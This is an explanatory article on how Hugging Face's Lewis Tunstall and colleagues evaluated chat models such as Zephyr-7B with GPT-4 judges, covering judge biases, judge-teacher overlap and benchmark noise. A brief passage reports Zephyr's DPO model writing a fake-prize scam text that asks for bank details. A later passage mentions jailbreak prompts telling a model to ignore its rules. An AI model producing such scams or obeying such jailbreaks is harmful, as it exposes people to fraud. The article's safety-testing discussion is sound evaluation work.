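# How Lewis Tunstall evaluates open chat models: GPT-4 judges, their biases and benchmark contamination

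## How GPT-4 came to grade chat models, and a 2023 test of its judgement

Lewis Tunstall is a senior research scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models and datasets. According to the biography for his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, he leads its post-training team, which turns raw language models into usable assistants, and used to be a theoretical physicist. In June 2023, he and six co-authors published a study that compared GPT-4's ratings of chat models with those of paid human annotators. Four months later, he was joint first author of the paper on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model whose main results were GPT-4 ratings.

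An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares other models' answers. In 2023 the usual judge was GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

### Why chat answers are hard to score

Older tests of language models ask questions with short right answers. MMLU, for instance, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, which a script can mark by comparing letters. A script can't mark a travel blog post that way. Researchers had long scored translations and summaries by counting the words an output shares with a reference text, but two good blog posts may share very few. People can compare the posts instead, but this is slow and expensive. The Stanford researchers who built AlpacaEval, an early test with an LLM judge, paid crowd workers about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, roughly ten hours' work. GPT-4 made the same number of comparisons in 24 minutes for $13.60.

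*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that GPT-4's grades pick up a quality that users notice and the older MMLU test misses. The researchers compared LLaMA-13B, a raw model from Meta trained only to continue text, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. On MMLU the two scored 47.0 and 52.1 out of 100, while GPT-4 gave their open-ended answers 2.61 and 6.39 out of ten. A smaller Vicuna trained on only 3,000 conversations scored 5.95 from GPT-4, against 2.74 for its raw counterpart, though its MMLU score was barely two points higher. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

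### From prompt to score

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. One asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. A maths item defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x at which f(x) = 0. (f(2) is 0, so a model that gets the first part right already holds an answer to the second.)

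The model being tested answers a question, then a follow-up in the same conversation. A script inserts the question and answer into a fixed prompt that instructs GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 writes a short explanation, then gives a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets so the script can extract it. For the second turn, GPT-4 sees the whole conversation but grades only the second answer. For questions such as maths problems, the prompt can include a reference solution. The tested model's score is the mean of its 160 ratings.

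Zheng and several co-authors belonged to LMSYS, the research group that also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In an early ranking graded by GPT-4, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. Among open models, Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, Koala-13B 5.35, OpenAssistant's 12-billion-parameter model 4.32 and Dolly-12B 3.28.

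AlpacaEval works by comparison. It has 805 single-turn prompts, and for each one the developers stored an answer from a baseline model, originally OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model under test answers the same prompt, a script shuffles the two answers, and GPT-4 picks one. The judge's instruction, which *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reproduces, names no criteria such as accuracy or depth. It tells GPT-4 to rank the two models as most humans would and to return the ranking alone, without an explanation. The score is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the tested model, with half a point for identical answers. The baseline therefore stands at 50 by construction. Vicuna-13B reached 70.4, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and GPT-4 reached 95.3. (A later version of the test corrects the score for answer length.)

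When a judge rates answers one at a time, as in MT-Bench, their order can't affect the ratings, and adding a model takes only 160 more ratings. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single ratings can miss small differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise comparisons when the judge model changes.

### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

To check GPT-4 against human judgement, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models on MT-Bench. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner between first-turn answers, they picked the same one 85% of the time. Two humans who both picked a winner agreed 81% of the time. These results are the source of the often-repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

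The 85% figure leaves out ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 matched a human in 66% of cases and humans matched each other in 63%. When GPT-4 rated answers singly, as it does for the MT-Bench score, it matched humans in 60% of cases. Some agreement is due to chance, since two judges picking at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two judges agreed, and p_e is the share in which chance alone would make them agree. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Using Zheng and colleagues' chance levels of 50% without ties and 33% with them, the 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 and the 66% gives 0.49.

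That second number has hardly changed with much stronger judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with MT-Bench's human votes and found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, alongside raw agreement of 79 to 85%. They attribute the gap to chance agreement. Some of it probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes and their kappa seems to include. If the frontier models of 2026 do about as well here as GPT-4 did in 2023, agreement may be limited by the human votes, which often conflict.

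The choice of models matters more to anyone who wants to use such scores, because GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs. Zheng and colleagues' six models ranged from raw LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself, whereas a developer comparing two versions of one model would see agreement closer to 70%.

AlpacaEval's figures are more modest. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of AlpacaEval's crowd workers on 69.2% of prompts, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the others on 65.7%. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority on 62.2%. The developers suspected that this reflected their crowd workers' habits more than a real human preference for longer answers.

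### Where GPT-4's verdicts went wrong

Zheng and colleagues also tested for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the judge both answers in each order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, favoured whichever answer came first 30% of the time, and favoured whichever came second 5% of the time. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave the same verdict only 23.8% of the time. The test was deliberately hard because the two answers were similar. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the far weaker LLaMA-13B, swapping the order rarely changed its verdict. To deal with the bias, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a reversed verdict as a tie.

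The test for verbosity bias, usually called length bias, used 23 answers containing numbered lists, each padded with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 8.7% of the time, or in two cases out of 23. The result is limited because repetitive padding is easy to spot, and the test did not cover answers made longer by new material.

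The 2023 test did not establish whether judges favour their own answers, a bias called self-enhancement. Compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. *Play Favorites* (2025), a later statistical study, found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in the same family. Weaker Claude models showed almost no such preference.

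GPT-4 also made errors when judging maths answers. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly. When it judged an answer of $295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and declared the answer correct. In 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. Showing it a reference solution cut that to three.

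Some of these faults have since faded. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for judges released in 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older OpenAI judges, beyond the changes caused by repetition alone. The newer judges also penalise padding. Smaller and cheaper ones can still be biased, as Norman and colleagues found with Qwen 3 8B. These improvements don't apply to scores from 2023, which came from that year's GPT-4.

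### The Hugging Face study of June 2023

By then, developers were releasing chat models with the claim that they beat ChatGPT some percentage of the time, often without mentioning that GPT-4 had been the judge. Nazneen Rajani, Tunstall and five colleagues set out to test GPT-4's judgement against human labels. Their Hugging Face blog post, *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, was also part of an effort to add human and GPT-4 ratings to the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company's public ranking of open models.

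They assembled 327 prompts, 25 of them about code, and collected answers from Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B, OpenAssistant-12B and Dolly-12B. Four models make six pairs, so each set of raters had 1,962 comparisons. Annotators from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, rated each pair for helpfulness and truthfulness on a scale from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better), with 4 and 5 for close calls. GPT-4 used the same scale with slightly different instructions, which listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. They also told it to give the rating before the explanation, the reverse of MT-Bench, so writing the explanation could not improve the rating.

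The team turned the ratings into Elo scores, which come from chess. Only the gap between two players' scores matters, and the expected chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their scores. The table gives the median estimates. The third column adds answers that trained people wrote to the same prompts, and the last two columns come from a version of the instruction that asked GPT-4 to correct its own bias.

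| | Scale AI annotators | GPT-4 | GPT-4, human answers added | GPT-4, asked to correct its bias | The same, with 4 and 5 as ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 1140 | 1134 | 1148 | 1066 | 1110 |
| Koala-13B | 1073 | 1082 | 1097 | 1105 | 1085 |
| OpenAssistant-12B | 986 | 972 | 985 | 1075 | 1075 |
| Human answers | – | – | 940 | 916 | 923 |
| Dolly-12B | 802 | 812 | 824 | 835 | 804 |

The annotators and GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24, but LMSYS also found this order, both by MT-Bench score and by Arena visitors' votes, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The sizes of the gaps between models are much less certain. On the annotators' ratings, the 5th to 95th percentile ranges for Vicuna (1061 to 1219) and Koala (999 to 1147) overlapped, and 96 of the 327 direct comparisons between the two were close enough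 to count as ties. A study of this size is large enough to distinguish Dolly from the other three, but not to distinguish Vicuna from Koala reliably, and teams improving a model usually need to measure gaps like the one between Vicuna and Koala.

GPT-4's ratings leaned heavily towards 1. The team had randomised the order of the answers, so neither end of the scale should have been favoured. They added a sentence to the prompt warning GPT-4 that models like it are "extremely prone to positional bias and tend to return 1" and asking it to remove the bias. The ratings then leaned the other way, though less strongly, and GPT-4 sometimes returned a 0, which is not on the scale. The ranking also changed to Koala first, OpenAssistant second and Vicuna third, but Vicuna returned to the top when the team counted ratings of 4 and 5 as ties. The gaps between the models are small enough that noise could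 explain part of the change, but a ranking that depends on one sentence in the prompt and on how ties are handled is weak evidence that one model beats another. Asking GPT-4 to score each answer separately substantially reduced the lean and kept the original ranking.

Agreement on single comparisons also varied with the kind of task. The correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the annotators' was 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.55 for creative writing, 0.46 for commonsense reasoning, 0.44 for question answering, 0.40 for summarisation and 0.33 for code, though the code figure is based on only 25 prompts. The team attributed the variation to people being better at noticing factual mistakes, which fits the bookshop example. The post doesn't report how well the human annotators' ratings correlated with each other, so it is hard to tell how far these figures fall below the highest achievable agreement.

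### Human answers in fourth place

GPT-4's ranking of the human answers puzzled the team most. It rated them at 940 and Vicuna at 1148. With a gap of 208 points, GPT-4 would be expected to prefer Vicuna's answer to a trained person's in about 77% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−208/400))). Human answers came fourth of five under every version of the instruction that the team tried.

They suggested that GPT-4 might favour the style of models trained on the output of large language models, and called this possible "unintentional doping" between training and evaluation methods developed side by side. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, whereas Dolly was trained on answers written by its developers' own employees. The body of the post offers this explanation as one hypothesis among many, but the list of takeaways states as a finding that GPT-4 is predisposed to prefer such models' answers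 to more factual and useful content.

The study's results do not support the stronger claim, that GPT-4 gave a bonus to models that had learned from ChatGPT. If it did, Vicuna should lead Dolly by more under GPT-4 than under human annotators, but it led by 322 points under GPT-4 and 338 under the annotators. The error ranges are wide enough to hide a modest bonus, but the comparison gives no evidence of one. The human answers don't settle the question either, because the post reports no annotator ratings for them, and the annotators might have preferred Vicuna's answers too.

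Length is the simpler explanation, and the team separately warned that GPT-4 was "heavily biased away from concise and correct answers" when the other model kept producing text. Half of the human answers ran to 42 tokens or fewer, around thirty words. Asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, the human wrote "Fiction". Koala wrote a paragraph about romance and magical realism that described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as a man. GPT-4 gave Koala the strongest possible preference and called its answer more detailed and accurate. Many readers would also find "Fiction" too thin, so the preference is defensible, but the praise for accuracy is not. GPT-4's instructions listed level of detail among the criteria, which must have encouraged it to favour longer answers.

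Later work gives the doping idea some support. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), researchers trained models on one language model's output and had judges related to that language model grade them. The judges favoured the trained models, with an average bias score of 8.9% when judge and data source belonged to the same series of models and 2.8% when they shared only a developer's wider family. The AlpacaEval leaderboard carried a caution that GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on its outputs. AlpacaEval's developers later played the problem down, reporting that such training seemed to affect win rates less than response length did and that judges from three companies had ranked a handful of models identically.

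## How Zephyr-7B was evaluated in October 2023

Tunstall's team used GPT-4's grades for Zephyr-7B's main results, even though the June study had given them good reasons to distrust those grades. Nathan Lambert, a Zephyr co-author, explained the choice soon after the release in *RLHF progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter. He wrote that MT-Bench and AlpacaEval had clear problems, but nothing else came closer to measuring whether people like a model.

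Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a raw language model with seven billion parameters. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to turn Mistral 7B into a helpful assistant without paying for human annotation. The report has 14 authors, with Tunstall and Edward Beeching as joint first authors.

### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

The team trained Zephyr in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. An early model trained on the full set made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out such phrases and kept about 200,000 conversations.

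In the second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learned from pairs of answers to favour the better one. These pairs came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Cui, Yuan and colleagues drew the answers from a pool of 17 models that included GPT-4, then showed GPT-4 all four answers together and had it rate each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zephyr's team labelled the answer with the highest mean rating "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". They used a random answer instead of the worst one because it made the pairs more varied and the two answers in each pair harder to tell apart.

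For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, DPO works with a margin:

m = β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π_SFT is the probability that the model from the end of the first stage assigns to it, and β is a constant, 0.1 for Zephyr. Training minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. GPT-4's ratings determine which answer in each pair is chosen and which is rejected.

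GPT-4 then graded the finished model on both chat benchmarks. This is judge-teacher overlap, where one model supplies the training signal and also grades the result. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it could count as "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". Ordinary contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, is easier to look for. Cui and colleagues searched for 13-word matches with AlpacaEval and two other test sets and removed 48 prompts. Such a search cannot detect a preference that the training labels share with the test grades.

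One of UltraFeedback's published examples shows how such a preference can enter the labels. The prompt asks for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. Falcon-40B gave a two-sentence answer, which GPT-4 rated 3 for instruction-following because it lacked detail. GPT-4 gave its own somewhat longer answer a 4 for the same reason, and gave 5 to two longer answers from other models. A model trained on many such labels would learn to write fuller answers. MT-Bench would score those answers higher whether or not readers wanted them, because its judge prompt also lists level of detail as a factor.

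It is hard to say how much of a high score comes from this, because GPT-4's preferences partly overlap with people's. As in the earlier agreement studies, the human raters who checked a sample of GPT-4's verdicts for the UltraFeedback paper agreed with GPT-4 slightly more often than with each other.

Cui and colleagues also ran a check that Zephyr's team did not. They used UltraFeedback to train a 13-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, then had people and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had no part in the labelling, re-examine 266 of GPT-4's comparisons. The model's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 64.3% according to the human majority and 76.1% according to Claude. If GPT-4's figure had mostly reflected its own quirks, it should have been well above the other two. But the averages hide large differences between GPT-4 and the human raters on individual test sets. On one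 of the three, GPT-4 reported 61.0% wins and the human raters 46.3%, while on another the human figure was 11 points higher. People liked the new answers too, but the training added little to the model's knowledge. It raised the average judged win rate by 16.8 points, but the average score on question-answering tests with fixed answers by only one point, from 63.3 to 64.3.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), researchers trained models on UltraFeedback answers written only by the highest-scoring, middle-scoring or lowest-scoring models in the pool. The results hardly differed, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4's choices of which answers to prefer and reject mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers.

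### The benchmark results

The table gives the main scores from the Zephyr report, with standard errors in brackets where the team had them. A dash means the public leaderboard had no score.

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | 7.34 | 90.60 (1.03) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 7B | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM | 7B | 6.19 | 87.83 (1.15) |
| Vicuna | 33B | 7.12 | 88.99 (1.10) |
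| Llama2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.66 (0.91) |
| WizardLM | 70B | 7.71 | – |
| Xwin-LM | 70B | – | 95.57 (0.72) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | undisclosed | 7.94 | 89.37 (1.08) |
| Claude 2 | undisclosed | 8.06 | 91.36 (0.99) |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 8.99 | 95.28 (0.72) |

Zephyr had the best scores of any 7B model in the comparison on both tests. The abstract highlights that it also surpassed Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench. Llama2-Chat-70B is ten times larger, and Meta trained it on a large and expensive collection of human feedback.

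On AlpacaEval the order was reversed, with Llama2-Chat-70B 2.06 points ahead. The combined standard error is √(1.03² + 0.91²), or 1.37, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much around 13% of the time. Tunstall and colleagues described the two models as within two standard deviations of each other, which is fair. But the MT-Bench lead needs the same caution, and the report has no standard errors for MT-Bench. As a rough guess, suppose that single ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The mean of 160 ratings then has a standard error of 0.2, and the difference between two models has one of 0.28. Zephyr's lead of 0.48 would be 1.7 standard errors, not much firmer than its deficit on AlpacaEval. (Both calculations treat the models' errors as independent. A question-by-question comparison would probably be more precise.)

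The two benchmarks also gave different results for GPT-3.5-turbo, which beat Zephyr by 0.60 points on MT-Bench but lost to it by 1.23 points on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gap is effectively a tie because it is less than one combined standard error. The questions probably explain much of the difference. A quarter of MT-Bench is maths and coding, where Tunstall and colleagues called Zephyr "much worse" than the proprietary models. Zephyr solved only 12.7% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test, according to its Hugging Face model card. AlpacaEval's prompts are mainly simple instructions, according to its leaderboard page.

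AlpacaEval was also becoming less able to separate strong models. Its baseline, text-davinci-003, was so weak by late 2023 that eight models in the table beat it between 87% and 96% of the time. Xwin-LM-70B scored slightly above GPT-4, but few people would have taken that as evidence that Xwin-LM was the better model.

### Which training step raised the scores

To find out what each stage contributed, the team fine-tuned Mistral 7B in four ways and ran both benchmarks on each version.

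| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 (1.63) |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 (1.23) |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 (1.44) |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 (1.22) |

The DPO-only model did badly partly because it never learned the format of a conversation. When asked a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, it answered correctly but then kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

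Tunstall and colleagues wrote that adding DPO to SFT gave "a large increase in both benchmarks". The score rose by 0.36 on MT-Bench and by 0.42 percentage points on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval rise is about a quarter of the combined standard error of 1.73, so the table contains no evidence of an increase on that test.

By contrast, the team understated the change in the third row. They wrote that further SFT on the best-rated answers made no impact, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 7.1 points, nearly four combined standard errors, and MT-Bench fell by 0.45. This is arguably the most interesting result in the table, because training the model to imitate the answers GPT-4 rated highest lowered the scores GPT-4 gave it, while one epoch of training to tell better answers from worse ones did no harm.

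The case for DPO is stronger than the table suggests, because the released model had three epochs of it. That model scored 0.70 higher on MT-Bench than SFT alone and 4.95 points higher on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gain is about three combined standard errors, so GPT-4 really did prefer its answers. A later experiment gives mixed evidence on whether they were also better by other measures. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applied DPO with UltraFeedback's original pairs to a different base model. The score rose by 0.072 on AlpacaEval 2, a newer version of the test, and by 0.037 on GSM8K. It barely changed (−0.001) on IFEval, where a script checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a word limit.

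### Overfitting that didn't lower the score

A model overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. The team saw clear signs of this after one epoch of DPO, when the model began to rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly. To their surprise, scores on the two chat benchmarks did not drop. The best version was trained for one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. Longer DPO training reduced performance only when the model had been through more than one epoch of SFT.

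The training log in Hugging Face's model card shows how far the overfitting went. The loss on training pairs was around 0.5 during the first epoch, 0.1 during the second and 0.01 during the third. On pairs held out of training, the loss rose from about 0.53 at the end of the first epoch to 0.60 and then 0.75. Accuracy on those pairs fluctuated around 80% and finished at 78%.

The loss can rise while accuracy holds steady because accuracy depends only on whether the margin m is positive, whereas the loss also depends on its size. As the margins grew, the model became more confident about every pair, including the fifth or so that it ranked wrongly, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. Before any DPO, the model in training is identical to the SFT model, so every margin is 0 and every loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. The final held-out loss was higher, at 0.75, so the released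 model did worse on new pairs than the SFT model by the measure that DPO optimises, even though GPT-4 gave it the best grades.

It is unclear what the later epochs taught the model. It did not get noticeably better at predicting GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers, so something about its own answers must have changed. Longer answers are a likely explanation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the original test favoured models with longer outputs, and the Zephyr report doesn't give answer lengths. Lambert noted in Interconnects that DPO on UltraFeedback also kept raising the AlpacaEval scores of Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI trained with Zephyr's settings. Its score rose five points in the first epoch and four in the second. Lambert was not sure that such gains reflected the changes the developers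 wanted.

The team trained versions of Zephyr for different numbers of epochs, compared them on MT-Bench, and reported the winner's MT-Bench score as the main result. The highest of several noisy scores usually overstates how good the model is. If nine equally good versions had scores scattered with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would be about 0.15 above their true level on average. That is too little to explain Zephyr's lead over Llama2-Chat-70B, but it is a sizeable part of the 0.34-point gap between the final model and the version trained with one epoch of DPO. Lambert thought that MT-Bench differences of this size were often within the noise, and said that choosing the highest score was common practice in research labs. AlpacaEval offers a partial check, since the published comparison of epochs used MT-Bench. The final model beat the one-epoch version on AlpacaEval by 4.5 points,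 or 2.8 combined standard errors, but the same judge graded both tests.

### The team's caveats and a wrong total

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that the study's main limitation was its use of GPT-4 as an evaluator. GPT-4 is known, they wrote, to favour models distilled from it (trained on its output) and models that give "verbose, but potentially incorrect responses". Both biases could have raised Zephyr's scores. They also warned that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent real use or advanced applications. AlpacaEval's developers had gone further in their documentation, advising against using the test in place of human evaluation for decisions such as whether to release a model.

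A sample in the report's appendix, which the team picked by hand to show that DPO had improved the model's handling of maths, also illustrates the point about verbosity. In this MT-Bench question, a startup invests $8,000 in software in its first year and half as much in its second. The model must give the total, and then say how much the startup will invest in the third year if it halves the amount again. The SFT model got both answers wrong ($16,000 and $8,000), and the DPO model got both right ($12,000 and $2,000). But the DPO model then added, unasked, that the total over three years would be $12,000, although the amounts it listed, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000, add up to $14,000.

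The DPO model's answers are clearly better, and a judge should prefer them. The false total still makes the second answer worse than a plain "$2,000". The report doesn't include GPT-4's grade for it. MT-Bench's reference solution would confirm the $2,000 but might well not include a three-year total, so the judge would have to do the arithmetic itself, and GPT-4 had failed to do that in Zheng and colleagues' bookshop example.

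The team did not assess safety. Their samples include a request for a scam text message, to which the DPO model replied with a message that offered a fake iPhone prize and asked for bank details, followed by a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. According to Hugging Face's model card, the team found that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" raised the MT-Bench score and made the model more helpful, but also made it likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. The card doesn't give the size of the gain in score.

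MT-Bench scores therefore guided the choice of training data as well as the number of epochs, but they could not measure any resulting loss of safety. Zheng and colleagues had said that their work largely neglected safety. Lambert later pointed out in Interconnects that Zephyr was the biggest outlier among the models in the Tülu 2 paper on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, and linked this to the filtering of refusals. He considered any ToxiGen score acceptable for downloadable weights but thought that a public chat service should add its own filters.

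## Judge scores in the 2024 releases, and what outside studies found

After Zephyr-7B, the team kept MT-Bench as its main test of chat quality but left AlpacaEval off its new model cards. It began to report scores from IFEval, which uses scripts to check instruction-following, alongside the judged scores. It also addressed safety, which it had not assessed for Zephyr. *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a February 2024 Hugging Face post by Shengyi Huang, Tunstall and five others, adapts a method from Anthropic in which a model criticises its own answer against written principles and then rewrites it. The team had Mistral-7B-Instruct do this for thousands of prompts that invite harmful answers, then trained Mistral 7B on the rewritten answers together with UltraChat.

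The team used MT-Bench to check whether this made the model less helpful. Adding 15% of the new conversations raised the SFT model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. (The post equates the 15% with 32,000 examples, but the set had only 21,300 rows for this stage, so 3,200 is more likely.) If the rough noise estimate for Zephyr holds here, a gain of 0.13 is well within the noise, so it is safer to conclude that helpfulness did not fall. The team was also cautious about the gain, and thought the new models had probably inherited some helpfulness from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which generated the answers.

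Under the heading "Vibes based evaluation", the team tested safety with ten harmful requests from outside the training data and counted the answers that avoided undesirable content. The new model avoided it ten times and a baseline without the safety data five times. With a jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules, the counts fell to five and one. A variant that refused with sarcasm did better after DPO, scoring ten without the jailbreak and nine with it. But the team recommended the variant's SFT version, which had scored nine and seven, because further testing showed that the DPO version was over-trained and too snarky, which the safety counts had not revealed.

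### MT-Bench beside IFEval

Three more chat models followed in 2024. Zephyr 7B Gemma, which the team built on a raw model from Google, has two named authors, Tunstall and Philipp Schmid. Zephyr 141B-A35B is much larger and came from a collaboration with the data company Argilla and the Korean university KAIST. Tunstall is one of its five named authors. StarChat2 15B, a coding assistant, has no named authors, but the commit history on Hugging Face shows that Tunstall's account made the first upload for its SFT version.

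The table combines scores from Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma*, *Model Card for StarChat2 15B* and *Model Card for Zephyr 141B-A35B*. The last column gives the average of four academic test suites for the first group, HumanEval, which runs the Python code a model writes, for the second, and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, for the third.

| Model | MT-Bench | IFEval | Other test |
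|---|---|---|---|
| **Zephyr 7B Gemma** | 7.81 | 28.76 | 47.47 |
| Zephyr-7B (2023) | 7.34 | 43.81 | 51.08 |
| Google's Gemma 7B chat model | 6.38 | 38.01 | 33.53 |
| **StarChat2 15B** | 7.66 | 35.12 | 71.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 4.17 | 14.23 | 80.48 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 6.80 | 43.44 | 50.60 |
| **Zephyr 141B-A35B** | 8.17 | 65.06 | 58.96 |
| DBRX | 8.26 | 52.13 | 48.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8.30 | 55.08 | 45.31 |

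In each group, one model has the best MT-Bench score and another has the best IFEval score. With three groups of three, that would happen 30% of the time if the tests were unrelated, so the pattern by itself proves little. Some individual gaps are stronger evidence. Zephyr 7B Gemma scored 0.47 higher than its predecessor on MT-Bench but 15 points lower on IFEval. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so that loss is roughly five combined standard errors, yet anyone who looked only at the judged score would have called the model an improvement. This was another case of judge-teacher overlap, because GPT-4 had ranked the new model's preference data.

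The new model did improve at maths, solving 45.6% of GSM8K's school maths problems, against 12.7% for Zephyr-7B. MT-Bench includes maths questions, so part of the new model's higher grade may reflect better answers. Both the base model and the training data differed from Zephyr-7B's, so the model card doesn't show what caused either score to change.

The judged score was less favourable to the 141B model than IFEval was. All three models in its group scored within 0.13 of each other on MT-Bench, which is probably noise, while IFEval separates them by 13 points in the 141B model's favour. Other research also gives reason to doubt that judged scores can stand in for other tests. *Style over Substance* (2024) compared LLM judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction-following, and reported no correlation.

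None of the three cards repeats the Zephyr report's warning about GPT-4 as an evaluator. The StarChat2 and 141B cards instead include a caveat that the team's scores may differ from published ones because it formatted every prompt with each model's own chat template.

These releases contain no comment on judges from Tunstall alone. The closest is an undated set of slides by Tunstall and Beeching for a talk, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. They annotated their own company's Open LLM Leaderboard with "Not Chatbot focused, leakage, overfitting". They listed MT-Bench and AlpacaEval without a similar warning, and Chatbot Arena as the human evaluation.

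### Zephyr in Chatbot Arena

Arena voters reversed Zephyr's best-known result, its MT-Bench lead over Llama2-Chat-70B. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) computed ratings from Arena data that run to at least late June 2024, and Llama2-Chat-70B had 1097 points to Zephyr-7B's 1057. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point gap means that voters would prefer the Llama model in about 56% of decided comparisons. The Arena order agrees with AlpacaEval, where Llama2-Chat-70B had been slightly ahead.

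Zephyr's earlier alpha version is a clearer test because its MT-Bench score, 6.88, was almost the same as Llama2-Chat-70B's 6.86. *Arena Learning* (2024) lists those scores alongside Arena ratings from English conversations. Zephyr alpha was rated 1040 (95% interval 1027 to 1057) and Llama2-Chat-70B 1097 (1093 to 1102), so the intervals are well apart. Losing only 56 to 58% of the time to a model ten times its size is still a good result for a seven-billion-parameter model, but it differs from the result in the Zephyr abstract.

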